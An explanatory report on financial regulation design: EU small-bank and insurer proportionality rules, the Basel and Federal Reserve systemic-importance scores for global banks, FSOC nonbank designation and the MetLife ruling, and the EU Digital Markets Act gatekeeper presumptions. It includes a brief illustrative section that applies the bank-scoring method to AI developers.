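The relief also extends to risk governance. Solvency II requires every insurer to have four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and an actuarial function. A small and non-complex insurer may give one person responsibility for several of them if it manages the conflicts of interest, but internal audit must stay separate from the other three. Combining functions saves on salaries but leaves fewer people to challenge decisions, so keeping internal audit separate preserves at least one independent check. The insurer may also assess its own risks and capital needs every two years instead of every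 year.

### What compliance costs small banks

The best European evidence on cost is the EBA's 2021 study. Legislators had asked the agency to find ways of cutting small banks' reporting costs by 10% to 20%. It sent a voluntary questionnaire to all banks in the European Economic Area and got usable cost figures from 251. The table shows their average annual spending on regulatory compliance from 2018 to 2020, as a percentage of total assets.

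| Type of bank | Banks in sample | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and non-complex | 163 | 0.07% | 1.03% | 37.15% |
| Medium | 49 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 19.98% |
| Large | 39 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.22% |

The median small bank spends a little over twice as much on compliance, relative to its assets, as the median large bank. A bank with €1 billion in assets would pay €700,000 a year at the small-bank rate and €300,000 at the large-bank rate. The ratio between the averages is about 26 to one, but a few extreme answers produce most of that gap. The medians are more believable, because a bank that spent 37% of its assets on compliance every year would not survive for long. They also agree with the US evidence that small banks pay proportionally more, though not overwhelmingly more.

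The EBA warns that banks with high costs had more reason to answer, so even the medians are probably too high. The sample is also narrow, since 137 of the 163 small banks were cooperatives and 98 were German. Cooperative banks often share a central provider for reporting, so their costs may not be typical of a small bank that works alone.

Among banks that gave a detailed breakdown, meeting the EBA's reporting requirements accounted for a median of 37% of compliance costs at small banks and about 18% at large ones. The agency made 25 recommendations, including fewer liquidity reporting templates for small banks, and estimated that together they could cut small banks' reporting costs by up to 15–24%, or €188–288 million a year.

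The estimated savings are less certain in euros than as a percentage. The study's main text puts the ongoing cost of EBA reporting at about €305,000 a year for each small bank, but an annex gives about €101,000 for ongoing and set-up costs together, so at least one figure must be wrong. The estimated savings fit the higher figure. If the lower one is correct, the same percentage cuts would save only about €43 million to €69 million.

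Cutting templates may also leave the main source of cost in place. When the EBA asked small banks what made reporting expensive, they most often cited the complexity of the underlying rules, which 93% rated as a high or medium-high contributor. A bank has to calculate its capital requirement before reporting it, and a shorter form doesn't make that calculation easier.

### Proposals to widen the category

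In mid-2025 BaFin and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, proposed letting small banks largely stop calculating risk-weighted capital if they met a single, much higher leverage ratio instead. This would save the banks much work, but a leverage ratio requires the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one, which could encourage banks to make riskier loans. A high ratio leaves more capital to absorb the resulting losses.

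An ECB task force responded in December 2025 with 17 recommendations, which banking.vision's *How the ECB is further developing the German Basel revolution* summarises. The task force would extend the small-bank regime and make the relief the same across the EU, with simpler governance requirements and less frequent, less detailed supervisory reviews. It mentioned foreign regimes that apply only one type of capital requirement but did not commit to the German plan. KZBS says the task force wants an asset limit above €5 billion, and the European Association of Public Banks (EAPB) puts the new limit at €10 billion.

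The EBA has its own programme, *Simplification and efficiency of the Regulatory and Supervisory Framework*, and in April 2026 it consulted on removing more reporting templates. But the €5 billion limit is in the regulation, so only the EU's legislators can raise it. The European Commission planned to publish a report on banks' competitiveness in July 2026, and the EAPB expected legislative proposals to follow.

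The EAPB represents promotional banks, which governments set up to finance projects such as infrastructure and social housing. In *Proportionality for Promotional and Public Banks*, it complains that a bank with more than €5 billion in assets cannot qualify for the simplified rules even if it meets the other eight conditions. Many of its members exceed that limit, although they lend largely to the public sector, work mainly in one country and do little or no trading. The association wants supervisors to consider size together with business model, risk profile and public mandate.

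The association also argues that a small bank with a complex trading book may be more dangerous than a large promotional bank. That is true, but the current definition already excludes such a small bank because it would fail the trading-book condition. The association's real objection is that the definition also excludes the large bank.

Size and the other conditions mostly measure different things. A simple business model makes a bank less likely to fail, while its size largely determines how much damage a failure would do. A €40 billion lender with a very safe business could therefore deserve closer attention than a €2 billion bank with an ordinary one. Public ownership has not always kept banks safe either, since several of Germany's state-owned regional banks needed rescuing in the 2008 financial crisis. But those banks might well have failed a risk-based test because they held large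 amounts of complex securities, which supports the association's case.

Its case is more promising for reporting, where rules can vary one at a time. The EBA has designed some of its newer reports with a core that every bank files and supplements that depend on factors such as how many derivatives or bad loans the bank has. A large, simple bank can then skip the derivatives supplement without also qualifying for every other form of relief.

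### The UK regime and other models

The United Kingdom inherited the €5 billion definition, and Better Regulation also includes the UK version. The Prudential Regulation Authority has since created a regime for "small domestic deposit takers", whose assets may average up to £20 billion over three years. In exchange for this much higher size limit, the UK permits a narrower range of business. KZBS sets out the other criteria, several of which are stricter than the EU's. At least 75% of a bank's lending and other credit exposure must be in the UK at all times, and 85% on average. The bank may not have a foreign parent, run a payment system or hold positions in commodities. Simpler disclosure and liquidity rules took effect in 2024. For example, a bank that gets at least half its funding from retail deposits can stop calculating the net stable funding ratio. From January 2027, a single capital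 buffer of at least 3.5% of risk-weighted assets will replace several separate ones.

Switzerland and the United States ask small banks to hold more capital in return for simpler rules, as the German proposal would. To qualify, Swiss banks need a leverage ratio of at least 8% and more liquid assets than the ordinary minimum. By 2024, 55 of the 221 firms in the two eligible size categories had joined. In the United States, 47% of eligible community banks were using the simplified capital test in mid-2025, before regulators lowered its minimum. Banks with more capital to spare were more likely to join, so a voluntary regime of this kind mostly helps banks that are already strong.

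### The case for caution

When the ECB task force published its recommendations, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said its members were "unanimously opposed to deregulation at the expense of financial stability". The task force wanted any simpler regime to have more conservative requirements, so that small banks would not become weaker.

Suppose a €4 billion European bank took large uninsured deposits from technology start-ups and put the money into long-term government bonds, much as Silicon Valley Bank did. It could pass every numerical condition in the EU definition, because it would have a small balance sheet, no trading book and few derivatives. It would then get simplified supervision of interest-rate risk, the risk most likely to ruin it. Only the supervisor's veto could prevent this, and American supervisors were slow to act on the weaknesses they saw at Silicon Valley Bank.

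A single failure of that size would probably do little damage. But small banks often have similar customers and investments, so one shock can hit many of them together. In Germany, small banks hold a third of all bank assets. Raising the limit to €10 billion would double the size of the largest bank that could qualify for the simplified rules.

The Swiss regulator can refuse a bank entry to its small-bank regime if its interest-rate risk is unreasonably high or poorly managed. The EU's new insurance rules go further and set a numerical limit. Adding a similar limit to the definition of a small bank would add little work for banks, which already have to measure this risk, and would make a higher asset threshold easier to defend.

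## Scoring the systemic importance of global banks

Regulators combine many measurements of the world's largest banks into one score for each bank. The score ranks banks by systemic importance, the degree to which one firm's failure would damage the wider system. The method comes from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international bank standards. The Federal Reserve rejected this approach for most of its categories but uses such a score to pick the banks in Category I.

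The score reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Two banks with identical balance sheets get the same score even if one has reckless managers. Banks with high scores must hold more capital, which makes failure less likely at the banks where it would do the most damage.

### From thirteen indicators to a surcharge

The committee gathers data from the world's 75 largest banks, from the banks on the previous year's list, and from any others that national supervisors add. It scores each bank in five categories, which each count for 20% of the total:

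- Size has one indicator, the bank's total exposures.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity has two, the bank's foreign claims and its foreign liabilities.
- Interconnectedness has three: claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and the securities the bank has issued.
- Substitutability concerns how hard the bank would be to replace. Its four indicators are assets in custody for clients, payments, underwriting of new shares and bonds, and trading volume.
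- Complexity has three: privately negotiated derivatives, assets that rarely trade and so have no reliable market price, and securities the bank holds for trading or possible sale.

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000. The result is the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The committee then averages the indicators within each category, except that underwriting and trading volume count half as much as the other two substitutability indicators. The final score is the average of the five categories, rounded to the nearest whole number.

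The committee caps scores in the substitutability category at 500. It added the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had a greater effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate custody, payments and underwriting. An earlier version of the Basel Committee chapter includes a hypothetical bank with 20% of all assets in custody, which gives it a substitutability score of about 837. The bank's final score is 283 with the cap but would be about 350 without it, and the bank would then need more capital.

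Any bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The shares for any one indicator add up to 10,000, so the average score in a sample of 75 banks would be about 133. The cutoff therefore selects roughly the banks of above-average importance among banks that are already large.

The committee sorts G-SIBs into "buckets" 100 points wide, each with its own capital surcharge. The BIS, which hosts the committee, lists the surcharges as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The table combines these surcharges with the 2026 list of banks, as reported by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

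| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Santander and Wells Fargo |

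The surcharge rises by one percentage point between buckets 4 and 5, twice the increase between lower buckets. Regulators try to keep bucket 5 empty, and the higher surcharge discourages banks from growing into it.

Supervisors can override the result in rare cases, but they may consider only the impact of a bank's failure, not its probability. A supervisor must meet a higher standard of proof to get a lower surcharge for a bank from its own country than to get a higher one, and the reverse applies to foreign banks. This makes it harder for regulators to favour their own banks or penalise foreign competitors.

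The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, publishes the list every November. According to the FSB (2025), besides meeting the capital surcharge, listed banks must hold enough capital and debt to absorb losses if they fail, and must plan for their own winding-up. Supervisors also expect more of their risk governance and internal controls. Only the surcharge depends on a bank's bucket.

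The surcharges take effect slowly. Those from the 2025 list apply from January 2027 but are based on data from the end of 2024. The only two changes on the 2026 list were BNP Paribas's move up to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG's move down to bucket 1. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the new surcharges, though Portfolio notes that a bank moving down can usually use its lower surcharge immediately.

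The method also depends on which banks have to calculate a score. In the United States, these are generally the banks in Categories I to III. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was in Category IV, so it did not have to calculate one.

### A bank with a score of 260

Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 250 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability, 200 for complexity and 150 for cross-jurisdictional activity. Its final score is the average of these, 260, which puts it in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%. If it has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €7.5 billion of capital.

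The bank would have to change a lot to leave bucket 2. To reach bucket 3, its category scores would have to rise by about 350 points in total. Doubling its share of the sample's exposures would add 300 points to its size score, but this would raise its final score by only 60 points, to 320, and leave it in bucket 2. Growth in custody and payments alone could not move it to bucket 3, because the cap limits the gain in its substitutability score to 100 points, which would add 20 to its final score. To fall to bucket 1, the bank would have to lose about 155 category points, for example by roughly halving its share of total exposures.

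Changes at other banks can also affect its score. If the sample total for every indicator fell by a quarter while this bank's own figures stayed the same, its score would rise to 340 and its surcharge to 2%. Exchange rates have a similar effect because the committee converts all amounts to euros. When the dollar rises against the euro, American banks' shares increase even if their business hasn't changed.

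### The second US method

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the US surcharge, also explains the current rules. The Fed uses a version of the Basel method, called method 1, to decide which American banks are G-SIBs. Each of the eight banks that qualify must then calculate a second score under method 2, and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges.

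Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding. For the other four categories, it multiplies the bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Fed based on global totals for 2012 and 2013. The Fed chose fixed coefficients so that a bank's score would depend only on its own business, which makes capital planning easier.

The Fed calculates the funding score differently, dividing a bank's weighted short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplying the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding and $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets scores 70. If it replaced some risky loans with safe bonds and its risk-weighted assets fell to $800 billion, its funding score would rise to 87.5, even though it would owe its short-term lenders the same amount.

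Method 1 is relative and method 2 is mostly absolute, so they respond differently when the whole industry changes. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, method 1 scores would stay the same, even though the failure of any one bank would probably expose its trading partners to larger losses. Under method 2, every bank's derivatives score would double.

Under method 2, by contrast, inflation alone can raise a bank's score. If prices and a bank's balance sheet both grew by 20%, the bank would be no larger relative to the economy, but its score in the four fixed-coefficient categories would rise by 20%. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. The Fed concludes that part of the method 2 increase did not reflect greater systemic risk.

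The difference between the scores doesn't prove this alone, since method 1 would also stay flat if American banks and their foreign competitors became more dangerous together. A comparison with the economy is more useful. Risk Quantum's estimate implied that adjusting the Fed's category thresholds for nominal GDP would raise them by about 42%. That estimate runs past 2024, and the funding part of method 2 is a ratio that doesn't grow automatically with a bank. Even so, the banks' measured activity seems to have grown more slowly than the economy, which supports the Fed's conclusion.

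### Window dressing

Regulators have measured many of the indicators only at year-end, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days in December, a practice called window dressing.

A small reduction can move a bank to a lower bucket if its score is just above a threshold. Suppose a bank scores 235 and cuts its share of the sample's derivatives by 1.5 percentage points. Its complexity score falls by 50 and its final score by 10, which moves the bank from bucket 2 to bucket 1. With €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it would need €2.5 billion less capital, and it could then rebuild its derivatives business in January.

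The Basel Committee reported sizeable year-end adjustments, particularly in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Its researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing by G-SIBs. A commentator in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* points out that companies outside banking may also tidy up their year-end accounts to impress investors.

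A year-end decline is therefore weak evidence about motive. Comparing banks at different distances from a threshold is more informative, because those closest to one gain the most from a small reduction. *Basel III Endgame*, a blog series by the consultancy Onepoint, describes BIS research on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. The research found that G-SIBs near a bucket threshold reduced their repo volumes in the last four days of the year, and only in positions visible on the balance sheet. An ordinary holiday slowdown would not be limited to those positions. Onepoint also cites a European Central Bank analysis that found a 25% decline in G-SIBs' repo volumes at year-end. That figure measures the size of the change but is weaker evidence that the surcharge caused it.

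The Basel Committee has proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values, as Finadium reports. It sought views on averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily values, and preferred daily ones. The more often banks measure, the less they gain from a brief reduction at year-end. If a bank cuts an indicator by 25% for the last four days of the year, its year-end figure falls by 25%. An average of four quarter-ends would fall by 6.25%, and an average of twelve month-ends by about 2%. A daily average would fall by less than 0.3%, so the bank would have to keep the indicator down for months to lower its average much.

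### The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the Fed proposed dividing the fixed coefficients in method 2 by 1.2. It chose this number to offset the gap of about 20 percentage points that had opened between the two methods since 2019. For a bank with 600 points from the four fixed-coefficient categories and 70 from funding, the total would fall from 670 to 570 if the funding score stayed the same. The bank's surcharge would fall from 3.5% to 3%, or by $5 billion if it had $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

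The Fed would then adjust the coefficients every year for growth in nominal GDP, averaged over three years. A bank whose indicators grew at this average rate would keep the same score, and one that grew faster would get a higher score even if its competitors grew just as fast. GDP is therefore a better benchmark than other banks' balance sheets for judging whether the economy could absorb a failure. If average GDP growth were negative, the Fed would leave the coefficients unchanged so that a recession would not raise capital requirements. The Fed also asked for comments on using consumer prices instead of GDP. Prices usually rise more slowly than nominal GDP, so under that option the score of a bank growing with the economy would still rise.

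The proposal would require banks to report certain indicators as averages of daily or monthly values, which would reduce window dressing. It would also reduce cliff effects. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the surcharge would rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would require $1 billion in extra capital instead of $5 billion. There would be more thresholds, but a bank would gain less by staying just below each one.

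The funding score would depend on the dollar amount of short-term wholesale funding instead of its ratio to risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve would set the coefficient so that funding made up about 20% of the G-SIBs' total method 2 scores. This could change which banks score highest. A bank with $300 billion of such funding and $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets currently scores 70, while a bank with $100 billion of funding and $400 billion in risk-weighted assets scores 87.5. Under the proposal, the larger bank's funding score would be three times the smaller one's. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that some large banks consider the new treatment unfair to diversified banks with large deposits.

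The proposed changes would lower capital requirements overall. *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements* (Getlen, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the surcharge proposal would reduce requirements for the largest banks by 3.8%, while the accompanying Basel III proposal would raise them by 1.4%. *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (Jones Day, 2026) puts the reduction at about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, for Category I and II banks. That figure is larger partly because it includes changes to leverage rules and stress tests.

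The Fed's board approved the proposals for public comment by six votes to one. Michael Barr, who had led the first review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, voted against them. *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that he called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the G-SIBs would save about $60 billion in capital. The annual index and the averages would improve the measurement of systemic importance, but they do not require a cut in total capital. The Fed could have adopted both and kept total capital the same by raising the surcharge for each score.

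EconoTimes reported that the surcharge rule and the rest of the capital package were still pending at the start of December 2026. According to Portfolio, bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

### An illustrative score for AI developers

A regulator could use the same method to rank AI developers. All figures in the table are invented for illustration. Each percentage is a developer's share of the sample total. The last measure concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

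| Banking category | Possible measure for AI | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Compute for training and running models | 28% | 1.5% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Users worldwide | 45% | 0.2% |
| Interconnectedness | Customers that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids | 30% | 0% |
| Substitutability | Business spending on AI models | 35% | 0.3% |
| Complexity | Hours that agents work without human approval | 22% | 0.5% |
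| Score | Average share in basis points | 3,200 | 50 |

The Basel cutoff of 130 would not work here. In a sample of ten developers, the average score would be 1,000, so the cutoff would include almost any firm with a noticeable market share. The table also omits the cap on substitutability, because every developer with more than 5% of business spending would reach it.

The score would be most useful for judging how much disruption a sudden outage would cause. If the large developer's models stopped working, many users and infrastructure operators would need a replacement at once, and competitors might not have enough spare computing capacity to serve them. The failure of a bank that processes a large share of payments would cause similar disruption.

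Some of the data already exist. Developers can calculate their own training compute, and outside researchers estimate it for some models. Companies announce user numbers, but they choose when to announce them and whether to count weekly or monthly users. Spending is harder to measure because many customers reach a model through a cloud provider or another company's software. For the same reason, a developer may not know that a power company depends on its model. The hours worked by agents should appear in logs, but a regulator would have to define what counts as human approval. These hours also differ in risk, since sorting emails is much less risky than controlling a power plant.

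Banking regulators solved a similar data problem by making disclosure compulsory. Under the Basel Committee standard, every bank with exposures above €200 billion must publish all thirteen indicators, even if it is not a G-SIB. A score for AI developers would need a comparable rule, with common definitions and a reporting threshold well below the cutoff. The EU AI Act's criteria for designating models include some of the quantities such a score could use, such as training compute and numbers of users.

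But even with perfect data, the score would not measure how dangerous a developer's models are. Suppose the small developer has built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the large developer's models cannot. The small developer still scores only 50. One malicious user could be enough to cause a disaster, so the developer's share of all users is a poor measure of the danger. If someone stole the model or the developer published its parameters, people could also use copies not counted in the developer's figures.

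Adding dangerous capabilities as a sixth category would not solve the problem. Even if the small developer received all 10,000 points in that category and the large one received none, the large developer would still rank higher, with a score of about 2,667 against 1,708, because averaging lets low scores in five categories offset the highest possible score in the sixth. This is why the Fed rejected a combined score for its other categories. A regulator could instead use the score to measure how much society depends on a developer, and test each model separately for dangerous capabilities. Either a high score or evidence of dangerous capabilities would then be enough to trigger stricter duties.

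A relative score would also miss a general increase in danger, because developers' shares would stay the same if all their models became equally more capable of harm. A score with fixed coefficients would rise as compute grew, but the coefficients would need frequent revision if compute grew much faster than the economy. Adjusting them for GDP, as the Fed proposes for banks, would then be far too slow.

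The regulator would also have to decide what each bucket requires. Buckets would suit duties that can rise in small steps, as a capital surcharge does, such as how often outsiders test a developer's models or how much money it must set aside to pay for harm. They would suit a requirement to have a board risk committee less well, because a developer either has one or does not.

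## Designation by a regulator or an automatic line

The Dodd-Frank Act used two methods to pick firms for stricter rules. Its original $50 billion line covered bank holding companies automatically, but other financial firms, such as insurers and fund managers, came under the rules only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated them. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which includes the heads of the main US financial regulators.

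Total assets are a worse guide to danger outside banking, which is a good argument for treating banks and other financial firms differently. A single asset line would treat a bank, a life insurer and a fund manager of the same size alike. Most large banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice. A life insurer may not have to pay most of what it owes for decades, and a fund manager mostly invests its clients' money, so the clients bear the losses.

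### The procedure under section 113

Section 113 of the Act lets the council place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and prudential standards. Judge Rosemary Collyer describes the procedure in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), which overturned one of the designations. A company is eligible only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from or relate to financial activities. The council must then conclude that either "material financial distress" at the company or the nature, size or mix of its activities could threaten US financial stability.

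Congress listed ten factors for the council to consider, including the company's leverage, its reliance on short-term funding, its links to other large firms, and how closely other regulators already supervise it. Two thirds of the voting members must support a designation, including the Treasury Secretary, so the Secretary alone can block one.

In 2012 the council issued guidance that split the review into three stages. The council would first compare many companies on uniform measures such as size and leverage, then study the most worrying ones using public and regulatory data. Both stages were internal, and a company learned that it was under review only at the third stage, when it could submit evidence and request a hearing.

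The council designated four companies under this power, which the law firm Paul, Weiss lists as AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. None is still designated. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold much of its lending business. It released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, both under the first Trump administration, and MetLife was the only one of the four to challenge its designation in court.

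GE Capital is the best example of designation reducing risk, since the company became smaller and simpler and was then released from designation. Its parent also had commercial reasons to leave lending, so designation was probably only part of the cause.

### Why MetLife won

The council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company had reached the third stage. Over the next year, officials met the company twelve times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. The council designated MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one. MetLife sued the next month, and Collyer overturned the designation in March 2016.

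MetLife argued that it fell short of the 85% test because its foreign insurance business did not count as financial activity. Collyer rejected that argument but found the council's decision "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, a judge may not substitute her own view for an agency's, but the agency must consider the relevant factors and explain any change of policy.

The council had not followed its own guidance. The guidance sorted the statutory factors into six categories, and three of them (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) were meant to show how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all six only to judge how much damage the company's distress would do. It insisted that the guidance had always meant this, so it never gave a reason for the change.

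A regulator can reasonably ignore a firm's likelihood of failure, as the Basel Committee deliberately does in its score for global banks. The council lost on this point because it had promised a different analysis and then denied that it had changed its approach.

Collyer also objected to how the council estimated the damage, writing that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". Under the guidance, a threat to financial stability had to be severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy". The council added up what other firms stood to lose, but did not subtract $48.7 billion of collateral that MetLife said would protect them. It replied that creditors might sell the collateral quickly and push down prices, which would spread the damage in another way. That could happen, but the council did not estimate the losses or the fall in prices.

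Finally, Collyer objected that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency directed to regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary" must consider costs. Dodd-Frank requires the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it finds appropriate, and Collyer read this as including costs. The council argued that a company's compliance costs are unrelated to risk. She disagreed, because billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more likely to fail.

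This is the most debatable part of the ruling. In the power plant case, "appropriate" described the decision to regulate, while in Dodd-Frank it describes only the extra factors that the council may add to a list. The costs were also hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that would apply to MetLife. Collyer replied that the council had called cost irrelevant, rather than postponing the question until the standards existed.

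Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling and that the government planned to appeal. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether section 113 requires the council to weigh costs.

The council has not designated a company since MetLife, more than a decade ago, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The MetLife ruling made the power riskier to use, because the council now has reason to expect defeat in court if it cannot estimate losses and costs. But the council could have fixed its departures from the guidance by explaining them or rewriting the guidance. Later councils also had political reasons not to act, as their changes to the guidance show.

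### Three rewrites of the guidance

The council replaced its 2012 guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed returning to most of the 2019 version. The table compares the versions, using the court's account of the 2012 guidance and the council's proposal in the Federal Register (2026) for the others.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address risky activities before considering individual firms | No | Yes | No | Yes |
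| Show that benefits justify costs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the firm is to get into distress | Vulnerability only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Conditions that "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The 2019 version made designation a last resort. Under its "activities-based approach", the council looks across a whole market for dangerous products or practices and asks existing regulators to deal with them. For example, if several insurers relied on funding that investors could withdraw quickly, the council might ask state insurance regulators to limit it. A limit would cover every insurer with the same weakness, whereas designating one insurer might help its competitors. But the council's formal recommendations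 to regulators are not binding, so it can wait months for a regulator that then decides not to act.

Requiring an estimate of the likelihood of distress makes designation even harder to justify. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the yearly chance of failure at a cost of $200 million a year. If the chance without designation is 0.2%, designation saves an expected $500 million a year and passes the cost-benefit test. If the chance is 0.02%, designation saves only $50 million and doesn't pass. Few estimates of such rare events are accurate to within a factor of ten, and a company tends to look safest in calm years, when regulators have the most time to act.

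The 2026 proposal addresses part of this problem by having the council assess the company as if the economy were weak and there were stress across the financial industry. The council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would also quantify costs and benefits where it reasonably could and consider the rest qualitatively.

Other parts of the proposal would make designation harder than under the 2023 guidance. After a preliminary review, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. It would count costs to the wider economy, including more expensive credit, as well as costs to the company. It would also treat regulations that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability, an idea that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes as new to the guidance.

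The council voted unanimously to release the proposal for public comment. In July, the council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, mentions votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version applies until the council replaces it.

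The 2023 version removed the main obstacles in the 2019 version, yet the council still made no designations. Easier procedures do not help much if officials don't want to use the power or doubt that a designation would survive in court.

### Presumption and rebuttal in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act uses numerical thresholds to identify "gatekeepers", large online platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, but a firm that meets the thresholds can argue that it should not be designated. Gatekeepers have special duties. For example, they may not favour their own services over rivals' services. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

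A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three criteria, and the Act attaches a numerical presumption to each:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes this if the company has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion.
- It runs a platform that is an important gateway to customers. The Act presumes this if the platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
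- Its position is entrenched and durable. The Act presumes this if the platform has met the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to rebut the presumptions, and some companies have succeeded. In 2023, for example, the Commission decided not to designate Gmail and Outlook.com, although both met the thresholds.

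ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to escape designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* explains that when the Commission designated it in September 2023, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper with less than €7.5 billion in EU turnover, and qualified through its market value instead. ByteDance argued that this value came mostly from its business in China and was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. It also called itself a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, which had launched short-video services that copied TikTok's features.

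The EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge in July 2024. According to *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024), the court found that ByteDance's high market value and TikTok's many European users showed that the company had the money and the potential to profit from those users. It also found that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since consolidated its position.

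Under the judgment, a company may also rebut the presumption with arguments that contain no figures, but they must bear directly on the thresholds, so ByteDance could not rely on the Act's general aims. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission had treated ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because its market value was enough to trigger the presumption. According to LexBlog, the court rejected this, holding that low turnover could help to show that a company has little impact in the EU. The court still found ByteDance's evidence too weak.

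ByteDance has appealed to the EU's highest court. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok, according to CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. In October an adviser to the court recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

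The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation. It opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and reached a preliminary view in June 2026 that both should be gatekeepers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* lists the Commission's reasons, including the services' large customer bases and the high cost of switching to a rival. A threshold of 45 million monthly users suits a social network better than a cloud service, whose customers are mostly businesses.

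Both companies objected, according to Maruccia in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Amazon argued that the Act's burdens could harm Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and AI services. Microsoft's objection would be hard to raise against a fixed threshold, because the same threshold would apply to Google.

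The EU AI Act gives the Commission a similar mix of powers over AI models.

### Weighing the two designs

MetLife and ByteDance got opposite results largely because the burden of proof fell on different parties, and the party that bears it usually loses when the facts are uncertain. In MetLife's case, the council had to explain how the distress of a healthy insurer would damage the economy, and its explanation had gaps. ByteDance lost because it had to show that it lacked the influence its size implied, and its evidence was incomplete.

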